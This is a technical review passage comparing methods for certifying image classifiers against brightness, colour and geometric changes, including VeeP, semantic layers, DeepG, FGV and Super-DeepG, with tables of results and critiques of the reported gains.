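Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on 14 combinations of network and perturbation, with 50 images for each. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The halving and equal-parts methods used the same semantic layers and verifier. They chose the width of the equal parts with a preliminary search, so that a bad guess wouldn't put that method at a disadvantage. Most runs used one graphics processor and had a 90-minute limit.

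On average, VeeP certified at least 96% of the maximal range in 29 minutes. Halving reached 74% in 54 minutes, and dividing the range into equal parts reached 73% in 62 minutes. The maximal range extends to the nearest misclassified image that a grid attack found. The true limit can't lie beyond that image, so each percentage is a lower bound on the share of the robust range that the method certified.

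These are some of the individual results, as the share of the maximal range and the average time in minutes:

| Images and network | Change | VeeP | Halving | Equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SuperConv | Brightness | 100%, 0.5 | 100%, 1.2 | 98%, 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | Brightness | 100%, 3.5 | 100%, 15.5 | 100%, 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Lightness | 100%, 10.8 | 100%, 45.9 | 76%, 32.6 |
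| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Hue | 99%, 27.5 | 62%, 59.1 | 77%, 48.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | Brightness and contrast | 96%, 73.4 | 49%, 144.6 | 30%, 164.1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | Lightness | 93%, 64.8 | 17%, 83.4 | 52%, 71.4 |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | Hue | 78%, 40.6 | 25%, 67.4 | 37%, 68.1 |

The ResNetTiny runs that varied both brightness and contrast had eight graphics processors and three hours, far more than the single-parameter runs on the same network.

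In seven of the 14 combinations, halving certified at least 98% of the range, and its only shortfall was that it took longer than VeeP. So the gap between 74% and 96% partly reflects the time limit. In a separate test without a time limit, on two networks with changes of brightness and saturation, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as using equal parts. VeeP took only 1.2 times as long as an ideal method that always used the best next width.

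VeeP's advantage over halving was greatest on the largest networks, ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and AlexNet for ImageNet, which have about 558,000 and 600,000 neurons. With three hours on eight graphics processors, VeeP verified an average of at least 96% of the maximal range, compared with 44% for halving, though on only ten images per combination. For brightness on AlexNet, VeeP verified 92% and halving 6%.

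These comparisons date from 2022 and may not hold for current verifiers. VeeP must finish each step before choosing the next, whereas α,β-CROWN can bound thousands of boxes at once, so failed attempts waste much less time. Predicting the width should still save time on networks so large that only a few boxes fit in memory.

### Tracing the network exactly along a path

For brightness, contrast or hue alone, the ExactLine algorithm of Sotoudeh and Thakur avoids relaxation by cutting the path of images wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. If the input goes linearly from q to r along a segment and changes sign, it crosses zero at the fraction q/(q − r) of the way. For example, an input that goes from 2 to −1 crosses zero two thirds of the way along. For the red pixel that turns green, the algorithm would cut exactly at yellow and find a margin of 0.25 throughout. It also gives the exact parameter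 value at which a classifier first fails, so there is no gap between a certified range and an attack.

The computation required depends on the number of linear pieces along the path. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes networks that reach the worst case of n^L pieces for L layers of n neurons, or 10^15 for five layers of 1,000 neurons. Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that, for randomly initialised networks, the average number of pieces along a curve is proportional to the number of neurons, and argues that this should still hold after training.

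Sotoudeh and Thakur traced three trained CIFAR-10 networks along the path from a black image to each test photograph, the same path as a contrast change from −1 to 0. Excluding some outliers, the networks averaged about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so tracing them should take less computation.

The method has several limits:

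- On large ImageNet networks, it took over an hour, mainly because of very large max-pooling layers. That implementation ran on ordinary processors only.
- Storing the neuron values at thousands of cuts can take hundreds of gigabytes, so the program has to work through long paths in sections.
- Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the positions of the cuts slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider the errors unimportant in practice, but a strict proof would have to account for them.
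- The network and the path must both be piecewise linear. This excludes vision transformers, and it excludes rotation with curved interpolation weights.
- It handles only one parameter. With two, the pieces are polygons instead of segments, and Sotoudeh and Thakur left that case to future work.

Mirman and colleagues' ApproxLine uses less memory than exact tracing because it replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which it passes through the network using interval bounds. It is still sound, and because it keeps a chain of segments and boxes, it doesn't have to include every average of the images. They tested it on a network that generates faces followed by one that recognises 40 attributes, such as baldness. Together the networks have nearly 100,000 neurons. Exact tracing often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics processor, and a fast convex relaxation proved nothing.

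When a full certificate is impossible, ApproxLine can still bound the share of a path on which the classifier's answer is correct. Mirman and colleagues gradually added a moustache to one face, and the recogniser's answer for the attribute "no beard" was wrong on part of the path. ApproxLine proved that the answer was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path.

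## How the certificates compare with those from pixel balls

Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much semantic layers and splitting gain over pixel balls for changes of hue, saturation and lightness. For each of 200 random test images, they computed five numbers:

- the largest change they could certify with naive conversion,
- the same with weighted conversion,
- the same with the semantic layer in a single pass,
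- the same with the layer and explicit splitting,
- the smallest change at which a grid attack succeeded.

The target for each image was one other class, picked at random, so the certificate proves only that the original class keeps a higher score than the target.

Three of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Two of these are fully connected, with six and five layers of 2,048 neurons, and the third is a small convolutional network. The fourth network, with four layers of 256 neurons, classifies German traffic signs. The verifier was CROWN for the fully connected networks and CNN-Cert, a related method, for the convolutional one. In the table of averages below, one unit of hue is 60 degrees, and saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

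| Change | Network | Naive | Weighted | Layer | Layer and splitting | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.00316 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, five layers | 0.00489 | 0.041 | 0.370 | 1.119 | 1.449 |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.0067 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Hue | Traffic signs | 0.01477 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
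| Saturation | CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.00167 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, five layers | 0.00286 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.346 |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00348 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Saturation | Traffic signs | 0.00951 | 0.020 | 0.38 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, six layers | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, five layers | 0.00076 | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.261 | 0.276 |
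| Lightness | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness | Traffic signs | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For the six-layer network, naive conversion certifies an average hue shift of 0.19 degrees, and weighted conversion certifies 1.7 degrees. The layer certifies 21 degrees in a single pass and 58 degrees with splitting. The grid attack first succeeds at 87 degrees.

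On this network, the naive certificates for saturation and lightness cover almost no change. A lightness shift of t changes a grey pixel's values by t and a vivid pixel's by at most 2t, so the certified shift of 0.00043 changes no value by more than 0.00086. That is less than a quarter of one step in an image file with 256 levels, so rounding would restore the original picture. With the layer and splitting, the certified lightness shift is 0.244, which changes a grey pixel's values by 62 steps.

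### Where the gain comes from

Dividing each column by the one before it gives three ratios, which measure the gains from using a separate range for each pixel, preserving the dependence between pixels through the layer, and splitting, in that order. The product of the ratios is the total gain over naive conversion. The last column gives the best certificate as a share of the grid-attack bound.

| Change | Network | Own ranges | Layer | Splitting | Total | Share of attack bound |
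|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10, six layers | 8.9 | 12 | 2.8 | 308 | 67% |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, five layers | 8.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 229 | 77% |
| Hue | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 6.9 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 268 | 91% |
| Hue | Traffic signs | 6.2 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 156 | 97% |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, six layers | 2.4 | 25 | 3.1 | 188 | 92% |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10, five layers | 2.4 | 17 | 2.7 | 114 | 94% |
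| Saturation | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 5.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 112 | 96% |
| Saturation | Traffic signs | 2.1 | 19 | 1.1 | 46 | 98% |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, six layers | 2.3 | 47 | 5.2 | 567 | 93% |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, five layers | 1.3 | 59 | 4.4 | 343 | 95% |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.1 | 40 | 3.4 | 284 | 90% |
| Lightness | Traffic signs | 2.0 | 27 | 2.5 | 133 | 91% |

A second traffic-sign network, trained on colour-shifted images, had almost the same total gains as the first.

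Separate ranges help most with hue, which the hue layer's formula may explain. Between two neighbouring corner colours, such as red and yellow, only one of a pixel's three colour values changes. Weighted conversion holds the other two fixed, which should improve the result by a factor of about 3 if the network's weights are similar across colours. The remaining factor of 2 to 3 could arise if the most vivid pixel in a picture is two to three times as colourful as the average one. Separate ranges can't help much with lightness, where the expected gain is at most about 2, because naive conversion lets every value move by up to 2t and they actually move by about t on average.

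The layer itself contributes the largest factor in every row, and that factor is highest for lightness. A lightness shift, like a brightness shift, moves nearly all values in the same direction, so the positive and negative weights cancel. For brightness on a CIFAR-10 photograph, the coin-toss model of the weights predicted a factor of about 55. The lightness factors of 40 to 59 are close to that, though they were calculated from heavily rounded figures.

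Splitting adds the least for saturation on traffic signs, where a single pass already reached 86% of the attack bound, and the most for lightness on the six-layer network, where a single pass reached only 18%.

### The claim of two to three orders of magnitude

In their introduction, Mohapatra and colleagues put the gain at around two to three orders of magnitude even without splitting. The raw figures don't support that. A single pass with the layer certifies 40 to 110 times as much as naive conversion, and the gain exceeds 100 in only two of the twelve rows (hue and lightness on the six-layer network). With splitting, the gain exceeds 100 in eleven rows, but the highest value is 567, short of three orders of magnitude.

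The layer alone improves on weighted conversion, the better baseline, by a factor of 8 to 59. The 59 comes from the five-layer network, whose results are in the paper's appendix. Without that network, the highest factor is 47. With splitting added, the factor is 20 to 261, and it exceeds 100 only in the three CIFAR-10 lightness rows.

Those three rows are also the least precise, because their weighted figures have only one significant digit. A printed 0.001 could be rounded from any value between 0.0005 and 0.0015, so the six-layer network's factor of 47 could be as low as 31 or as high as 94. The range is narrower for the five-layer network, between 39 and 78, because its naive figure is 0.00076 and weighted conversion should do at least as well.

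The paper's improvement columns are inconsistent. For the CIFAR-10 networks they give one less than the ratio to weighted conversion, but for traffic signs they mostly give the ratio itself. The entry for hue with splitting on the six-layer network is 51, which matches the grid attack's 1.456 rather than the certificate's 0.974, which is 35 times the weighted figure. The corresponding entry for traffic signs, 22.31, fits neither convention, and the raw figures give 25.4.

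### Distance from the true limit

With splitting, the certificates reach between 67% and 98% of the grid-attack bound. They reach at least 90% in every row except the two for hue on the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, ten of the twelve in all. As with VeeP's results, these shares are lower bounds on the true ones. The attack's grid was only about as fine as the parts used in splitting.

Hue is circular, so shifts of up to 3 units in either direction cover the whole colour wheel. If no hue shift makes the classifier mislabel an image, that image has no limit, and its contribution to the hue average depends on where the search stops. It would count as fully certified if the certificate reached that point too. The averages for traffic signs, 2.31 and 2.39, are close enough to half a turn that such images may explain part of the 97%.

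### Brightness and contrast together

For brightness and contrast, which have two parameters, Mohapatra and colleagues set the largest contrast change to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, then looked for the largest brightness shift they could certify along with it. They show the average results in a chart without listing the values, so readers can't recompute the gains as they can for colour.

A calculation shows why pixel balls should do especially badly here. Let the brightness shift be at most B and the contrast change at most C, in either direction. For a linear margin m with weights w_i, and leaving clipping aside, the label is safe if

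B·|Σ w_i| + C·|Σ w_i x_i| < m.

A ball has to be large enough for both changes at once, so naive conversion requires

(B + C·max x_i)·Σ|w_i| < m.

In the earlier two-pixel example, with the image (0.6, 0.5) and the margin x₁ − x₂, a contrast limit of 0.05 uses 0.03 of the permitted radius of 0.05, leaving 0.02 for brightness. The true brightness limit, including clipping, is 0.475.

The radii certified for real networks leave little room for changes in contrast and brightness. Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0258 on an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The strokes of a digit have values near 1, so a contrast change of 0.01 leaves about 0.016 for brightness, and one of 0.03 exceeds the average radius. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average radius was 0.00114. A contrast change of 0.01 moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.005, more than four times that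 radius, so naive conversion would usually fail even without a brightness shift.

### How much depends on the verifier

Using the same verifier, CROWN, for all columns is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the layer. But CROWN's bounds are looser on a large pixel ball than on a short range of one parameter, so part of the gain comes from this looseness and would shrink with a better verifier.

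*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports an attack on a CIFAR-10 network with the same shape as the six-layer one, and possibly the same one. The attack succeeded at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.0187. Fast-Lin, the method introduced in that paper, certified an average radius of 0.0009, and CROWN certified 0.00114. Even a perfect verifier could therefore raise the average radius to at most about 21 times Fast-Lin's figure, or 16 times CROWN's.

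If the naive results grew by the larger factor, the certified hue shift would rise from 0.19 to about 4 degrees. The layer with splitting would still certify changes about 15 times as large in hue, 9 times in saturation and 27 times in lightness. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over different images, but they show that a better verifier alone can't make naive conversion match the layer with splitting.

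If a perfect verifier improved weighted conversion's results by the same factor of 21, the layer's advantage with splitting would drop to a factor of less than 2 for hue and about 4 for saturation, but would still be about 12 for lightness. It is unknown whether boxes would gain as much as balls.

The baselines also did not split the hue range. A verifier can divide this range into short parts and enclose each in its own box, centred on a shifted image instead of the original. According to Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, earlier work on rotation, brightness and contrast already converted the changes to ℓ∞ sets and split the parameter range.

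Suppose an image has the six-layer network's average figures, and the width a box can cover shrinks steadily to zero at the attack bound. Certifying the same 58 degrees of hue in one direction would then take about 30 boxes or 250 balls. Lightness would take roughly 350 boxes or 800 balls. That was a lot for the processors Mohapatra and colleagues used, but current verifiers can bound many boxes or balls at once on a graphics card. The gains in the table therefore measure the range that one pass can certify, and the layer's lasting advantage may be that it needs far fewer passes.

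Training also affects the comparison. None of the networks in the colour tables was trained against ℓ∞ attacks. In the Fast-Lin experiments, such training raised the average certified radius of a three-layer MNIST network from 0.022 to 0.173. Both conversions would look better for a classifier trained this way, but nobody has published hue figures for one.

### What the averages leave out

Certifying against a random target class makes all the certified ranges larger than they would be in ordinary use, where the certificate has to cover every other class. For the three-layer MNIST network just mentioned, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0221 against a random class and 0.0183 against the runner-up, which is 17% less. The traffic-sign network's average hue range of 139 degrees is overstated for the same reason. The ratios between columns should be less affected, since every method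 was tested against the same target.

Users also can't tell from an average range how many images are safe. An average of 58 degrees could mean that every image withstands 58 degrees, or that half withstand 116 and the rest none. If a camera's colours drift by up to 20 degrees, its user needs the certified accuracy for all shifts up to 20 degrees, which Mohapatra and colleagues don't report. Elboher and colleagues come closer by reporting, for their runway classifier, the share of correctly classified images verified at each of several fixed brightness and contrast limits.

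The networks were small and weak even for 2019. The CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 60 to 70% of test images correctly, so their certified accuracy couldn't exceed that at any range. The traffic-sign networks reached 94 to 95%. Each row describes a single trained network, but certified robustness can vary greatly between training runs, which is the subject of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026).

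### Later comparisons

No published work appears to repeat this comparison on larger networks or with a verifier from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the gain on a modern classifier is unknown.

The closest follow-up in scale is VeeP. In that paper, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen write that ordinary verifiers do very poorly when they replace such a change with the smallest pixel ball that contains it. But all the methods in their experiments use semantic layers, so the experiments measure only the benefit of better splitting.

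Recent work on lighting changes has moved to keypoint detectors, which locate landmarks such as the nose and wing tips of an aircraft, and uses baselines other than pixel balls. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness via Robust Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, remove neurons to make detectors easier to certify against brightness and contrast changes. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verify detectors on all weighted averages of an original image and several altered versions of it. They compare checking all the keypoints jointly with checking each one separately.

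*DeepCert* (2021) provides some independent evidence on classifiers, because it lists verified ℓ∞ radii and verified haze levels for the same images. These are the figures for three images and two models:

| Image | Model A: radius | Model A: haze | Model B: radius | Model B: haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |

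Haze is usually modelled by mixing each pixel with a fixed fog colour. A haze level of h then changes a pixel's value by at most h, and by nearly that much if the pixel is black and the fog is white. For a picture with such a pixel, naive conversion would certify a haze level about equal to the pixel-ball radius. The directly verified levels are 87 to 311 times as large. These ratios are consistent with the gains from the semantic layer with splitting, but they come from only three images, and the radii have only one significant digit.

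The radius of the pixel ball is also an unreliable guide to which model withstands more haze. On image 4, model B's radius is three times model A's, but model B withstands less haze. On image 114, the radii are equal, but model A withstands twice as much haze as model B.

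## Bounding rotation, scaling and shearing

After a hue or brightness shift, each pixel's new value depends only on its old value and the size of the shift. Rotation computes each pixel from values elsewhere in the picture, and the angle determines which ones. A verifier can still treat the angle as the network's only input, but it has to bound a much more irregular function.

### How a rotated pixel gets its value

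Suppose the centre of the picture is at (0, 0) and neighbouring pixels are one unit apart. To find the value at position (x, y) after a rotation by θ, the software turns this position back by the same angle:

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ, y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The source point (x′, y′) usually lies between four pixels of the original picture. Bilinear interpolation averages these four, giving the pixel at (k, l) the weight

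max(0, 1 − |x′ − k|) · max(0, 1 − |y′ − l|).

Scaling and shearing change only the formula for the source point, which is (x/λ, y/λ) for scaling by a factor λ and (x − my, y) for shearing by a factor m.

Take a black picture of 21 by 21 pixels with a white horizontal line, one pixel thick, through its centre. The pixel at (9, 1) is just above the line, near the right edge. If the picture turns anticlockwise by 3 degrees, this pixel's source point is (9.04, 0.53). The white pixels at (9, 0) and (10, 0) have weights of 0.453 and 0.019, and the other two neighbours are black, so the new value is 0.472. At other angles the value is:

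| Angle | 0° | 2° | 4° | 6° | 6.34° | 8° | 10° | 12° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The pixel goes from black to white and almost back to black within 12 degrees of rotation. Its brightness changes by about 0.16 per degree, or 40 of the 255 steps in an image file, and peaks sharply where the line passes over the pixel.

Pixels further from the centre change faster, because one degree of rotation moves the source point by about 0.017 times its distance from the centre. For a corner pixel, this shift is 0.33 pixels on an MNIST digit, 0.38 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.75 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. The same range of angles is therefore harder to certify at higher resolution. The curve can also have a kink wherever the source point moves into a new square of four pixels.

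### The rotation layer

Mohapatra and colleagues built a semantic layer for rotation that doesn't use bilinear interpolation. Each original pixel gets a weight of max(0, 1 − its distance from the source point), and the layer divides the weights by their sum. If the source point is 0.3 to the right of a pixel and 0.3 above it, that pixel gets a weight of 0.54 instead of the bilinear 0.49, and the diagonally opposite pixel gets 0.01 instead of 0.09. A certificate for one rule therefore doesn't strictly cover pictures rotated with the other.

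The weight of any one original pixel is zero at most angles and can rise to 1 within a narrow range. Straight lines enclose such a spike badly, and a single pass over the whole range certifies almost nothing. Implicit splitting, which bounds the layer on many parts of the range within one pass, helps only a little. These are the average certified angles in degrees for 200 test images, each with a random target class:

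| Network | One pass, no parts | One pass, 10 implicit parts | 0.5° intervals, 100 implicit parts each | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, two layers, ℓ∞ training | 1.376 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, five layers | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
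| Traffic signs | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

With ten implicit parts but no explicit splitting, the averages are below 3 degrees on MNIST and below 0.05 degrees on CIFAR-10. Rotating a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.05 degrees moves its corners by about a fiftieth of a pixel.

Splitting the range into explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees makes the certificates useful. Reaching 46.24 degrees in one direction takes about 93 passes, whereas explicit splitting alone would have needed roughly 40,000 parts. The certified angle is at least 90% of the attack angle (after rounding) on MNIST and traffic signs, but only 35 to 39% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks may fail between the certified angle and the attack angle, or the bounds may be too loose.

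Mohapatra and colleagues also varied the width of the explicit intervals and the number of implicit parts, using ten images and a three-layer MNIST network. The average certified angles were:

| Implicit parts | 0.3° intervals | 0.5° | 0.8° | 1.0° | 1.2° | 1.5° | 2.0° | 3.0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
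| 8 | 50.09 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.15 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 50.12 | 50.0 | 40.1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 50.18 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 50.24 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

The result depends mostly on the width of the implicit parts. Five combinations, ranging from 0.5° with 5 parts to 2.0° with 20, have parts 0.1 degrees wide, and all five reach 40.0 degrees. Every combination with parts narrower than 0.07 degrees reaches about 50. So for this network, one explicit interval of 2 degrees with 20 parts does as well as four intervals of 0.5 degrees with 5 parts each, and needs a quarter of the passes. The 3-degree intervals do worse than expected from this pattern, perhaps because one pass must also certify all averages of the rotated images. The figures cluster at multiples of ten, which suggests that the search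 advanced in large steps, so small differences between them mean little.

### Bounding the whole transformation with DeepG

Rotating a pixel involves sines, cosines, products and maxima. A verifier that encloses each operation separately loses some precision at every step. In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed treating the whole calculation as one function g(θ) for each pixel and enclosing that function between two lines. Their system, DeepG, finds the lower line wθ + b as follows, and the upper line in the same way:

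1. It samples angles θ₁, …, θ_N from the interval and computes the pixel's value at each. A linear program then finds the line that stays below all the samples with the smallest average gap:
 minimise (1/N) Σ [g(θ_i) − wθ_i − b], subject to wθ_i + b ≤ g(θ_i) for every i.
2. The line may still rise above the curve between samples. DeepG bounds the violation f(θ) = wθ + b − g(θ) using a proven limit L on how fast it can change. On a piece with centre c and width h, f is at most f(c) + Lh/2. DeepG keeps dividing the piece with the highest bound until it knows the largest violation to within a tolerance ε.
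3. If the search returns the value v, DeepG lowers the line by v + ε, which makes it a valid bound at every angle.

The limit L is sound because DeepG computes it by applying interval bounds to the derivative of the transformation. With several parameters, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and the steps are the same.

Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of a digit rotated by 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians). At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.9θ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7. With ε = 0.02, the search finds v = 0.08, so the final lower bound is 0.97 − 0.9θ.

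DeepG passes these lines to the DeepPoly verifier. Unlike constant bounds, they record how each pixel depends on the angle, so the verifier retains some of the relationship between pixels. The next table compares these lines with interval bounds, using the same splits and roughly equal running times. Each row starts from 100 images, and its percentages are out of those the network classified correctly before any change.

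| Images | Change | Random attack succeeded | Interval bounds certified | DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Translation ±2 pixels both ways | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
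| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

For rotation on CIFAR-10, the attack and DeepG together settle 98.6% of the images. The four-parameter change on MNIST is much harder and leaves 66% of the images undecided. All these networks were trained on images changed in the same way and on ℓ∞ attacks, so the rates don't apply to networks with ordinary training.

Balunović and colleagues also tried linear bounds on each operation separately, to test whether bounding the whole transformation certified more images. This method certified 14% of images for translation, 23% for scaling and 12% for shearing, while DeepG certified 90%, 75% and 38%. Interval bounds certified no images for any of the three.

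DeepG doesn't need many samples. With 100 samples, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the certified share from 54.8% to 96.5% and added only 0.1 seconds to the time for computing the bounds. Using 10,000 samples and an ε of 0.00001 raised the share only to 98.2% and took 46.1 seconds.

The method also worked on a residual network with 312,000 neurons. For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, the verifier certified 91.1% of images using DeepG's lines and 1.3% using interval bounds. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image and running the verifier took 528 seconds, so with a network this large, most of the time went into analysing the network.

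### Piecewise linear bounds

A single line can't closely bound a sharp peak. In the earlier example, the value of the pixel at (9, 1) rises to 1 at 6.34 degrees and falls to 0.11 at 12 degrees. The upper line with the smallest average gap from 0 to 12 degrees follows the rising side and reaches 1.89 at 12 degrees. Adding a line for the falling side and taking the lower of the two gives an upper bound within 0.001 of the true curve.

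Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, use this kind of bound. With q pieces, each pixel satisfies

max_j (w_j θ + b_j) ≤ g(θ) ≤ min_j (w̄_j θ + b̄_j), for j = 1, …, q.

They divide the interval into q parts and solve one linear program for each. Each program minimises the gap over the samples in its own part, but its line must bound the samples from the whole interval. A search like DeepG's then shifts the lines to make them sound. All their experiments use two parts.

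The lower bound is a maximum of lines, so it can only bend upwards. For the pixel with the peak, the best lower bound of this form is nearly the straight line between the endpoints. It is only 0.06 at 6.34 degrees, where the true value is 1, and adding more lines would hardly raise it. Splitting the interval at the peak instead makes both bounds accurate to within 0.001 on each side, even if each bound is a single line there.

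Batten and colleagues compared bounds with one and two pieces on 50 MNIST digits without splitting the parameter range, using the VENUS verifier with a 30-minute limit for both. On a small convolutional network, adding the second piece raised the certified share from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, from 18% to 50% for shearing and from 0% to 32% for translation. It also reduced the average time for rotation from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because tighter input bounds left less work for the verifier.

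The gain over DeepG's published results is smaller, and much of it comes from VENUS, which solves mixed-integer programs and is more precise than DeepPoly:

| Images and change | DeepG's lines, DeepPoly | Single lines, VENUS | Two pieces, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

On CIFAR-10, changing the verifier and adding limits on the pixel values together account for 10.8 of the 11.8 percentage points. Batten and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the small effect of the second piece to the test's narrow intervals, over which the pixel curves are already almost straight.

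### FGV and very narrow intervals

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, took the opposite approach. Their Fast Geometric Verifier, FGV, uses plain interval bounds but divides the range into a huge number of parts. For each part it computes

1. an interval for the source point of every pixel,
2. intervals for the interpolation weights,
3. the weighted sums of the image's pixel values, which give an interval for each rotated pixel,
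4. interval bounds through the network.

The source points and weights depend on the transformation and the image's size, not its contents, so FGV can compute them once and reuse them for every image of that size. Typically more than 99% of the weights are zero, so FGV stores only the nonzero ones and processes all pixels in parallel on a graphics processor.

Interval arithmetic does not account for the four weights always adding up to 1, so its bounds can be too wide in bright areas. For rotations between 3 and 4 degrees, it bounds the pixel at (9, 1) between 0.460 and 0.647, only slightly wider than the true range of 0.472 to 0.630. If the whole area were white, the pixel would stay at exactly 1, but interval arithmetic would give 0.82 to 1.19 before clipping. In a black area, every weight multiplies zero, so there is no error. This may be one reason why FGV works much better on digits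 with a black background than on photographs.

Yang and colleagues paired FGV with a training method that makes networks easier to certify with interval bounds. On MNIST, they certified 94.2% of 10,000 images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, in 0.00045 seconds each. DeepG certified 86% of 100 images on its own network, in 19.12 seconds each, which is 42,623 times as long. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified 65% of the same 100 images, but FGV took 0.465 seconds and DeepG took 78.18 seconds. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is better to train a network for certification and use a fast, loose verifier than to use a precise verifier on a network without such training, though this doesn't help someone who has to certify an existing network.

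### Super-DeepG

In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues kept DeepG's single lines but replaced its slow steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The team works at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and its eventual goal is to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

DeepG's linear program has a simple solution, because the best lower line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, it could move up slightly and reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample θ_p in turn. A line through it with slope A stays below the other samples if

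max over θ_k < θ_p of s_k ≤ A ≤ min over θ_k > θ_p of s_k, where s_k = (g(θ_k) − g(θ_p)) / (θ_k − θ_p).

The average gap is smallest at the upper end of this range of slopes when θ_p is below the mean of the samples, and at the lower end otherwise. (The paper prints these cases the wrong way round.) In DeepG's example, the mean angle is 0.38. For the sample at 0.1, the slopes to the four later samples are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. The smallest is −0.9, which gives the same line as the linear program.

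To make the line sound, Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with N equal pieces. If r(θ) = g(θ) − Aθ − B is the gap between the curve and the line, and W is the width of the whole interval, then

r(θ) ≥ (smallest gap at the centre of any piece) − LW/(2N).

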